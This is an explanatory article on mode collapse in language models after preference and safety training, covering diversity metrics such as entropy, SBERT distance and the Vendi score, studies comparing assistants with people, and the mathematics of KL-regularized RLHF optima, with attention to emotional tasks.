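# Mode collapse in language models after preference and safety training, and its effect on emotional tasks

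## What is mode collapse in a language model, and how is it measured?

Mode collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its probability on a few answers even though many good ones exist. In an everyday example from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a user who repeatedly asks an assistant to recommend a film or a holiday destination gets variations on the same few ideas, whereas five people would probably give five different answers. This narrowing mostly appears after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The subject is contested because that training also makes the assistant more useful and less harmful. Mode collapse matters especially for tasks that involve emotion, because people often want and give quite different answers to the same question in those tasks.

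Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole reply is the product of these token probabilities, so the model defines a distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write this distribution as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. A user normally sees a single draw from it. Researchers examine its shape by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation. Zhang and colleagues draw ten replies per prompt, and Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, draw sixteen. These samples are small, so a kind of reply that the model gives 5% of the time will be absent from ten draws about 60% of the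 time.

Sampling settings also affect diversity scores. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks each token. At 1 they stay as the model computed them, and below 1 likely tokens become more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, concluded that such settings mostly change a text's form and have little effect on its content. Zhang and colleagues sample at temperature 1, whereas Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

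### From base model to assistant

The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the words "I failed my exam", a base model may continue with the next line of a novel, a forum post or a diary, since any of these could follow in its training documents. Post-training is everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant, and the result is called an aligned model.

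The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. People write some of these examples, and other language models write many of the rest.

The next stage, preference tuning, trains the model on judgments of which response is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps: feedback collection, reward modeling and policy optimization. First, people compare two responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns from these choices to score any response. Finally, the language model writes responses and is updated to make high-scoring ones more likely, while a KL penalty limits how far it moves from a reference model. Direct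 preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but no reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the score comes from a check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. There is no comparable check for whether a condolence is good, so RLVR can affect emotional tasks mainly as a side effect of training on other things. Olmo 3, the family of open models that Karouzos and colleagues study, has public snapshots from after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so researchers can compare the same model at each stage.

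Safety fine-tuning is post-training meant to make a model refuse or soften harmful content. It is defined by this purpose, not by a separate algorithm. A developer can add refusals to the SFT examples or ask raters to prefer the more careful of two answers. Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as the main strategy for fine-tuning language models before release, with the stated goal of making them safe. It is therefore hard to tell which part of a change in a finished commercial model came from safety data and which from raters' general tastes.

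### What counts as collapse

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, and *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) calls it a known shortcoming of GANs. A GAN that has learned from photographs of ten kinds of animal but draws only three of them has dropped modes. Any missing mode is a failure in a GAN, because the training data is the standard. The standard is less clear for language models, because post-training is meant to move the model away from its original data. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the writer Gwern's website, applies the term by analogy to the loss of "diversity" or "creativity" after preference training. It also suggests that the problem persists because the typical single answer gets better, while the loss shows only across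 a large body of outputs, which a casual user never looks at.

"Model collapse" is a different problem, the decay that sets in when models learn from text that earlier models generated. Karouzos and colleagues cite Ilia Shumailov's group for the finding that repeated rounds of this training make the tails of the distribution, the rare cases, progressively disappear. Mode collapse, by contrast, can happen in one round of post-training, even on data written entirely by humans. Even specialists mix up the names, as when the research group EleutherAI lists a 2024 workshop paper by Laura O'Mahony and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, with "Model Collapse" in the title.

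The definition includes the condition "where many good ones exist" because a concentrated distribution is not always a fault. A model that answers "4" every time to "What is 2 + 2?" has a very concentrated distribution and is correct. Dierking and colleagues point out that post-training is meant to narrow the distribution, making desirable behavior reliable and undesirable behavior rare. The same pressure can also make legitimate alternatives less likely.

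Studies use "output diversity", meaning how much a model's responses differ, for several different comparisons. The most common is among replies to the same prompt, such as ten replies to "I failed my exam". Another is among replies to different prompts, to see whether the reply to "I failed my exam" resembles the reply to "My dog died" or "I got the job" more than it should, for example because all three open with the same validating sentence. Kirk and colleagues measure both. They score the diversity of sixteen replies to each of 500 prompts and average the scores, and they also take one reply from each prompt and score the diversity of those 500 together. They treat low diversity across prompts as evidence for the mode collapse that the pseudonymous writer janus had attributed to RLHF in 2022, though others disputed that attribution.

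Variety across models is separate from variety within one model. If assistants from five companies all answer the failed exam in the same way, the user gains nothing by switching between them, even if each one varies a little from draw to draw. Models can also be compared with people, since a model can be more varied than another model and still be less varied than a small group of people. Zhang and colleagues had eight people write an answer to each of 100 prompts. They regard the result as roughly a lower bound on human variety, since all eight worked or studied at one institution.

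These comparisons usually rely on neutral prompts, which give no hint of what the user wants. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" to mean that the answers to such prompts concentrate on one perspective. They distinguish this from a loss of "in-context steerability", the ability to take up another perspective when the prompt asks for it. An assistant that consoles by default might still be able to give blunt criticism on request, which would be a much milder problem than consoling regardless of what it is told.

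Mode collapse is a loss of spread in a model's answers, which is easy to confuse with a shift in their average. Suppose raters score the warmth of five replies from a base model, on a scale from 1 to 7, as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the aligned model's replies score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the average has risen by one point and the spread is unchanged. If they all score 4, the average is unchanged but the spread has fallen to zero. Only the second case is mode collapse. The two changes are harder to separate when there are only two possible answers, because going from an even split to 95–5 shifts the average and also cuts the variance from 0.25 to about 0.05. Even then, a model can go from 20–80 to 80–20, reversing its preference without changing the spread. A report that aligned models write more cheerful stories than base models is therefore not evidence of collapse unless it also shows that the range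 narrowed.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

The most direct measure of spread is Shannon entropy. Sort the replies into kinds, let pᵢ be the share of replies of kind i, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy, H, is measured in bits. It is zero when all the replies are of one kind, and it grows with the number of kinds and with how evenly the replies are spread among them. Raising 2 to the power H gives the "effective number" of answers, which is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. Friedman and Dieng take this idea from ecology, where the effective number of species describes a population's diversity.

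Here are two invented sets of ten replies to "I failed my exam".

| Kind of reply | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 4 | 9 |
| A question about what happened | 2 | 0 |
| A plan for the resit | 2 | 1 |
| A joke to lighten the mood | 1 | 0 |
| A blunt remark about preparation | 1 | 0 |
| **Entropy** | 2.12 bits | 0.47 bits |
| **Effective number of answers** | about 4.4 | about 1.4 |

For set A, sympathy contributes 0.4 × 1.32, two other kinds of reply contribute 0.2 × 2.32 each, and two more contribute 0.1 × 3.32 each. The sum is 2.12 bits, so the effective number of answers is 2 to the power 2.12, or about 4.4. For set B, the sum is 0.9 × 0.15 plus 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits, and the effective number is about 1.4. Ten replies of ten different kinds would give the maximum of 3.32 bits, or ten effective answers.

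A plain count of kinds would give 5 and 2. Zhang and colleagues use this measure, counting the distinct kinds among k samples. It is easy to read but doesn't reflect how evenly the samples are spread across kinds. A set split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 also counts as five kinds, though its effective number is only 3.4.

Before counting the kinds of reply a model gives, a person or program must decide what the kinds are, which is harder than the counting. For example, "That's rough, what happened?" could be classed as sympathy or as a question. Zhang and colleagues count two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, a story with the same plot and new character names is the same story. They labeled 1,100 pairs of replies this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100. The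 rule seems sensible for stories, but it also treats differences of tone and style as mostly trivial. Tone may be most of what a reply offers someone who is upset, so the rule could well undercount variety on emotional prompts.

Researchers can avoid the sorting by computing entropy over the next token from the model's probabilities. O'Mahony's group distinguishes this token-level variety from variety among finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The distinction matters because different tokens can lead to the same meaning. If a model divides its probability between "I'm so sorry" and "I'm really sorry", there is some entropy at the second word even though both phrases mean the same thing.

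### Measures that compare the texts themselves

Most studies have thousands of replies and cannot sort them by hand, so they rely on automatic scores. The simplest count distinct word sequences: single words, pairs, and so on up to runs of five. The plain proportion of distinct sequences falls as texts get longer, because words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this by dividing the number of different sequences, U, by the number one would expect if the same quantity of text, T sequences, came evenly from a vocabulary of size V:

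EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

EAD measures wording, not meaning. Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to answer the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set of answers ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while another consists of five ways of saying that nothing happened. Across 200 such sets, human ratings clearly separated the varied sets from the repetitive ones, but a distinct-sequence score did not. The error can be large in practice. For one Olmo 3 model writing stories, Karouzos and colleagues report that EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 after post-training, which on its own would suggest a large gain in variety, while a measure based on meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

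That measure based on meaning is SBERT distance. A separate model, Sentence-BERT or a similar one, turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The score is the average cosine distance between all pairs of replies, and it is 0 when every reply has the same embedding. SBERT distance is probably the most common semantic measure in this literature, but the evidence on how well it works conflicts. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures by separately varying how many categories a dataset held (variety), how evenly it filled them (balance) and how far apart the categories were (disparity). Average pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but its correlation with the true ordering fell by about half on real sentences, and the researchers advise against using it. But in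 *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) report that the same kind of score can distinguish varied sets from repetitive ones with about 90% accuracy on one part of Tevet and Berant's benchmark.

The difference may come from the texts tested. Su and colleagues used datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences on up to fifty topics, while Tevet and Berant used sets of five short replies to one context. Sixteen answers to one prompt are much more like Tevet and Berant's sets, so SBERT results on mode collapse are somewhat reliable about whether diversity rose or fell. They are less reliable about by how much, because the score flattens out as the number of kinds of reply grows. If m equally common kinds of reply are completely unlike one another, the chance that two random replies differ is 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises this chance from 0.5 to 0.75, but doubling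 again to eight adds only 0.125.

The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng, avoids the flattening. It takes a table K of the similarities between all n replies, finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n (a set of numbers that sum to one and show how many independent directions the replies occupy), and computes exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ). If replies of the same kind have similarity 1 and replies of different kinds have similarity 0, the scores equal the effective numbers in the table above, 4.4 and 1.4. Real embeddings don't separate kinds this cleanly. Two replies about a failed exam share a topic and many words, so their similarity may be high even when one consoles and the other scolds. If that similarity is 0.7, two equally common kinds score about 1.5 instead of 2. Because the score depends on the embedding model, *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026)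 compares systems only under a single embedding model. Su and colleagues found no perfect measure, but ranked Vendi second as a general-purpose choice, behind Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network.

Another approach is to measure contradiction with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which reads two replies and estimates whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, a score near 0 means that the replies all imply each other, a score near 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a higher score means that they contradict each other on balance. This works well for questions of opinion but rather poorly for consolation, because most things one might say to a disappointed student, such as "I'm sorry to hear that" and "When is the resit?", neither imply nor contradict each other. High scores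 are also ambiguous. On contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictory samples reflected a real plurality of positions or an incoherent model.

Incoherence is a problem for all of these scores, because nonsense is varied. Khoriaty and colleagues try to correct for this by showing a base model the replies one after another and measuring how surprising the last one still is once the model has read the others. They then multiply by a term that is small when the replies are individually implausible. Random noise scored close to zero, as it should, but one of their two scoring models rated scrambled replies of several types above coherent ones, so the correction is only partial. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, by Alexander Shypula and colleagues (2025), handles this more directly by counting variety only among outputs that pass a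 quality threshold.

Output length can also affect measures of diversity. Kirk and colleagues found clear differences between models on short summaries but no meaningful ones on general instructions. They suspect this is because their measures work best on outputs of about a sentence. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can distort the comparison.

### Affective tasks

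An affective task requires a model to express, portray, judge or respond to emotion. Examples include writing a eulogy, giving a character in a story a convincing fit of jealousy, rating how angry an email sounds, and replying to a student who failed. The term also covers how warm, excited or flat the assistant itself sounds while doing other tasks.

Such tasks often have no single correct answer, partly because the prompt leaves out so much. The student may be devastated, relieved, or tired of sympathy and looking for a timetable. Even with all the facts, two careful readers of the same email can disagree about whether it is angry or merely curt, without either being wrong. Researchers call this kind of disagreement human label variation, to distinguish it from error. A model that always returns the majority label is correct by the usual scoring but misrepresents how people read the email.

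Some replies are still bad, such as mocking the student, and in a conversation about suicide a bad reply can be dangerous. The most varied set of replies is also not necessarily the best. Set A contains a blunt remark about preparation that some people would be glad to see the model lose. If post-training took a model from set A to set B, the fall from 2.12 bits to 0.47 would measure the loss of variety, but not whether the three lost kinds of reply were worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues make a related point about viewpoints: a model could score high on statistical spread after losing some perspectives, or look collapsed and still have the ones that matter most. In mathematics, a researcher can discard the wrong answers and measure the variety among the rest. Doing the same with condolences requires someone to judge which replies are good, and people disagree about that.

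## How similar are the answers that current assistants give?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how often assistants repeat themselves on open-ended requests. They took 100 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and collected 50 answers to each from each of more than 70 models. The requests included one for a metaphor about time and one for a motto for a social media page about wealth and success. The sampling settings (temperature 1, top-p 0.9) left plenty of room for the answers to vary.

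The researchers scored each set of 50 replies by its average cosine similarity. The average exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the sets, whereas replies paired at random from across all the prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Looser sampling made only a modest difference. At temperature 2 with min-p, which drops tokens much less likely than the top candidate, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Two answers can score 0.8 without being near-duplicates. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to unrelated prompts are a very weak baseline, since any two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They reanalyzed the original replies of 43 of the models, using pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs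 was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm sorted the ideas. The pairs in the original study therefore exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which is a real difference but much smaller than the difference from unrelated prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* also describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

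The content of the replies is easier to interpret than their similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues describe the metaphors about time as forming two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new replies from 15 more recent models and used a language model to identify what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in only 13.6%. In the original replies from the 43 models, the river's share was 90.2%. Much of the remaining variety came from replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, 85% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Although Schaeffer and colleagues wrote their paper as a critique, their count is arguably better evidence of concentration than the similarity scores they criticize.

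Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, including love, hope and friendship, and replies about most of them varied more than replies about time. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the replies that a language model could classify. Typically, then, one idea appears in about half the replies to a topic, and the rest are spread over many less common ideas.

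### Comparison with people

This concentration might reflect how people write. The river metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this with a small crowdsourced pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the results as a human baseline.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in NoveltyBench by answering 100 of the prompts themselves. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies printed in the paper, while the eight researchers named eight different cars. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist" three times, then "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". The researchers' suggestions included Winter, Oolong, Tony and Greg. When asked to pretend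 to roll a 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave only numbers from 13 to 17. The researchers' numbers ranged from 7 to 20 but also skewed high, with six of the eight at 13 or above.

Across the benchmark's 1,100 prompts, ten replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 1.76 distinct answers on average, and ten from GPT-4o contained 2.88. Both models date from 2024. Results for two open model families show that smaller models from the same period often gave much more varied answers.

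| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The utility score combines variety with quality. A reward model grades each reply from 1 to 10, a repeat of an earlier answer scores zero, and each successive reply counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, because the user may have stopped asking. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36. The quality term is necessary because distinct answers can be poor. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all twenty models, but its utility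 was below that of the 8-billion-parameter model, so many of its answers must have been poor. The smallest Gemma model had both the most variety and the highest utility in its family, so the extra variety of smaller models is not always due to error alone.

The human comparison has two weaknesses. The eight writers knew they were building a test of variety, which may have nudged them toward unusual answers, such as Greg as a name for a filly. If so, the group's variety may not be the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues assume it is. The comparison is also between one model and eight people. As the researchers note, one person who answered the car question ten times would probably name the same car each time. Whether an assistant should answer like a varied group or a consistent individual depends on whether the concern is one person who asks for comfort or the many people who bring similar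 troubles to the same model.

### How much of the possible range do models cover?

Counting distinct answers reveals little about what is missing unless the valid answers can be listed. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) chose tasks where a rough list exists. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, to name or write about a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher. They used six formats, such as a poem, a short story or a biography, which made 36 prompts, and collected 100 replies to each prompt from every model. They compared the people named with Wikipedia's lists for each profession.

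Ten replies to the same prompt contained few different valid names, from an average of 1.9 for Gemini 3 to 4.0 for Qwen 2.5. When asked for an article on a well-known physicist, Llama 4 wrote about Stephen Hawking all 100 times. Raising the temperature changed the framing and the prose but generally not the person. For example, when asked for a story about a chemist, Gemini 3 wrote about Antoine Lavoisier at temperatures of both 1.0 and 1.5.

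Together, the ten models named only 2% of the composers listed on Wikipedia and 24% of the women philosophers, with the other professions in between. These percentages depend heavily on the length of the lists. The models named more composers (121) than women philosophers (77), but Wikipedia lists 4,983 composers and 316 women philosophers. Requests for a "well-known" composer would not be expected to elicit most of those 4,983 names. It is more informative that the models named only 121 composers in about 6,000 replies, but there is no human comparison for this figure, and people asked for a famous physicist would presumably often name Einstein too.

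The models could name many more people than they did by default. When Kirsten and colleagues listed the names already given and asked for someone else, Gemini 3 gave an average of 88 valid names over 100 rounds. Ten replies obtained by asking "Can you suggest a different person?" contained 8.2 valid names on average, compared with 2.9 from ten separate conversations. These results look more like the default collapse that Dierking and colleagues describe than a loss of knowledge. The default still matters because many users will never ask for an alternative. Someone who receives a sympathetic paragraph after failing an exam may be especially unlikely to ask for a different kind of reply.

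### Convergence between models

Jiang and colleagues found that switching between assistants adds less variety than one might hope. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Some replies shared exact phrases. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though both come from the same developer.

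The similarity scores again need a baseline. Different ideas in answer to the same prompt already score about 0.7, so two assistants with different ideas would score near the bottom of the range between models. The top of the range is harder to explain that way. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people, in work that *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) summarizes. On standardized creativity tasks, they found that different models' answers resembled one another substantially more than people's answers did, even after they controlled for differences in response structure. This is probably the best support for the claim that models converge, though standardized creativity tasks differ from the requests users usually make.

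Answers still depend partly on the model. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 replies that 25 models gave to one prompt and found that the 50 most similar to one another came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be about 22 if the model made no difference, whereas it would be one if each model's replies resembled only each other. Kirsten and colleagues found that Gemini models proved Fermat's little theorem, a standard result about prime numbers, by induction, while GPT models tended to use a theorem of Euler's.

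Their name counts suggest how much variety a user could gain by switching between models. With ten replies to each of the 36 prompts, single models produced between 30 and 85 valid names in total, and the ten models together produced 227. The total would have been 538 if no two models had shared a name, so the overlap is large. But the combined list is still more than two and a half times as long as the most varied model's list, partly because it draws on ten times as many replies.

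*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) finds that models express similar meanings in different forms, and that embedding similarity hides the difference. This difference may matter little in a product description, but readers would notice it in a condolence. Two assistants could both convey that the loss must hurt and that the pain will pass, yet differ a good deal in warmth, length and rhythm. A high embedding similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two assistants have the same emotional manner.

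### Information and change over time

Embeddings can also hide differences in content. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, give the example "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory". With the embedding model they used, this sentence has a similarity of 0.94 to the same sentence with "not" inserted, and 0.805 to a version with "quantum" in place of "information", which is a different and false claim.

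Their study, led from the University of Copenhagen, counts claims instead. For each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, K-pop and the Falklands War, the researchers gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. A language model broke the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims. An NLI classifier then grouped claims that entailed each other, and the researchers computed the effective number of distinct claims with the same entropy formula as for kinds of reply.

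Wright and colleagues estimated how much of each model's full distribution of claims a sample had captured, then trimmed the samples until this coverage was equal. Comparing equal numbers of claims could have made the difference in variety between models look too small, because a thousand claims might include everything a repetitive model would produce but only a small part of what a varied one would.

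No model's answers were as varied as the baseline of up to 40 Google results per topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims, and the web pages averaged 3,110. The web pages were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 15.7% less varied than the web pages. The university's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and reports that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. The actual gap is somewhat larger than measured, because the search samples had lower coverage than the models' and the researchers could not fully correct for this. Like NoveltyBench, the study also compares one model with many people, since the web pages had many different authors.

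As in NoveltyBench, larger models produced less varied answers. Compared with a baseline of about 910 effective claims for medium-sized models, small models produced about 219 more and large ones about 186 fewer. Giving a model search results to read before it answered added about 656 effective claims.

Variety rose over time in every model family except Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, whose replies contained more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o's. When Wright and colleagues scored the same replies by embedding similarity, as Jiang and colleagues had done, most of the upward trend disappeared, along with the effects of model size and search results. Assistants may therefore seem to have stayed equally repetitive for years partly because of how similarity was measured.

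The improvement does not show up in every kind of task. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, ten replies from Gemini 3 contained 1.9 valid names on average, compared with 3.5 for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.2 and GPT-4o 2.5, a difference small enough to be noise. One possible explanation for the two results is that newer models include more distinct details in a long answer but still choose the same subject. For example, a newer model might write a hundred essays that are all about Einstein, even if they include many more facts than its predecessor's essays did.

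If that is right, the progress Wright and colleagues report may not carry over to emotional tasks. The important choice in a reply to bad news is what kind of reply to give, which is more like choosing a physicist than adding facts about one. They also left out creative-writing prompts, and a good condolence makes few factual claims. Their measure doesn't check whether claims are true, so an invented detail raises a model's score as much as a correct one.

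### What the missing base model leaves open

Samples from finished assistants show that their answers are concentrated, but not which stage of training caused this. Wright and colleagues, for example, tested only models that had already gone through instruction tuning. One would need to know how often the same model's base version chose the river metaphor before attributing that choice to preference tuning. If the base version also chose it 80% of the time, preference tuning would not be the cause.

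Several other explanations fit the same data. Einstein and the river are common in human writing, so a model trained only to imitate text would favor them too. Jiang and colleagues say the causes of the similarity between models are unclear, and suggest shared data sources or training on text written by other models. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models are less varied because they memorize more, which would mean that at least some of the narrowing happens before post-training. But developers may also post-train large models differently from small ones, and the samples cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

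Comparing a model's output with human writing on the same subject can sometimes rule out faithful imitation. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) measures narrowing relative to the available training data, and gives the example of models that write only positive reviews of books that human readers disagreed about. The uniform praise is therefore not a copy of what people wrote. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing an affective task, since a review expresses how a reader felt. The model could have learned to write positively from the example responses in SFT, from preference tuning or from safety data. Separating these requires snapshots from each stage of one model's training, such as those of Olmo 3.

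## Why does the training objective favour a few answers?

One possible cause of the narrowing is the training objective, the quantity that RLHF adjusts a model to maximize. The objective is simple enough that one can calculate which distribution of answers would score best, and under common settings that distribution is narrow.

For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward model's score for reply y. Let π be the distribution of the model in training and π_ref that of the reference model, usually the same model as it stood after SFT. RLHF maximizes

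J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model favors replies that the reference model rarely gives.

Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring reply every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse" and treats it as a flaw in plain reward maximization. With the penalty, how much variety remains depends on β, the penalty's weight.

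The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives DPO from the same objective, so the optimum below is also the one that DPO aims for.

### The distribution that scores best

To find the optimum, put both terms under one sum and take out −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so divide each by their total, Z. This gives a proper distribution:

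π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective leaves J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. In the ratio between any two replies a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

The final odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. Here is an invented example with three consoling replies to "I failed my exam".

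| Reply | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 50% | 1.0 | 49% | 18% | about 0% |
| A question about what happened | 30% | 1.2 | 36% | 81% | about 100% |
| Reassurance about the resit | 20% | 0.8 | 16% | 1% | about 0% |
| **Effective number of answers** | 2.8 | | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

At β = 1 the optimum is close to the reference model. At β = 0.1 the question's slightly higher reward multiplies its odds relative to sympathy by e², or about 7.4, and at β = 0.01 by e²⁰, or about 485 million. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. A given β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

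In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues draw two main conclusions from this ratio. The first is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³. If rewards vary and the penalty is weak, training that succeeds in reaching the optimum would therefore produce a collapsed model.

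The other conclusion is that when two replies earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps their starting odds whatever the value of β, because the exponential factor is 1. If sympathy and the question scored the same, sympathy would stay ahead by 5 to 3. This case is standard in RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. The result is milder than the paper's title suggests, because the optimum keeps the reference model's imbalance between good answers without making it worse. However, lowering β does not correct that imbalance.

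When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. In the example, sympathy is more likely when β is above about 0.39, the question is more likely when β is below that, and the two are equally likely only at that value. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which looks like the opposite conclusion. The proof shows only that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. That probability could be one in 10⁴³, so low that no user would ever see the answer. GX-Chen and colleagues instead ask whether all high-reward answers have high probability, which is closer to what a user would notice.

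### Is reverse KL to blame?

A common explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty above uses "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained model's replies. "Forward" KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's replies. Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both.

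GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this intuition doesn't carry over to RLHF. A single bell curve has to compromise because it cannot have two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to have many, and a flexible distribution can match a two-peaked target under either kind of KL. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, not from the target. Changing its direction therefore changes the target itself. With forward KL the optimum becomes

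π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the three consoling replies, this gives about 21%, 75% and 5% at β = 0.1, compared with 18%, 81% and 1% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01 the question gets 97%. Forward KL is gentler at the same β, but the optimum still narrows as the penalty weakens. Equal rewards also leave the starting odds unchanged, as before.

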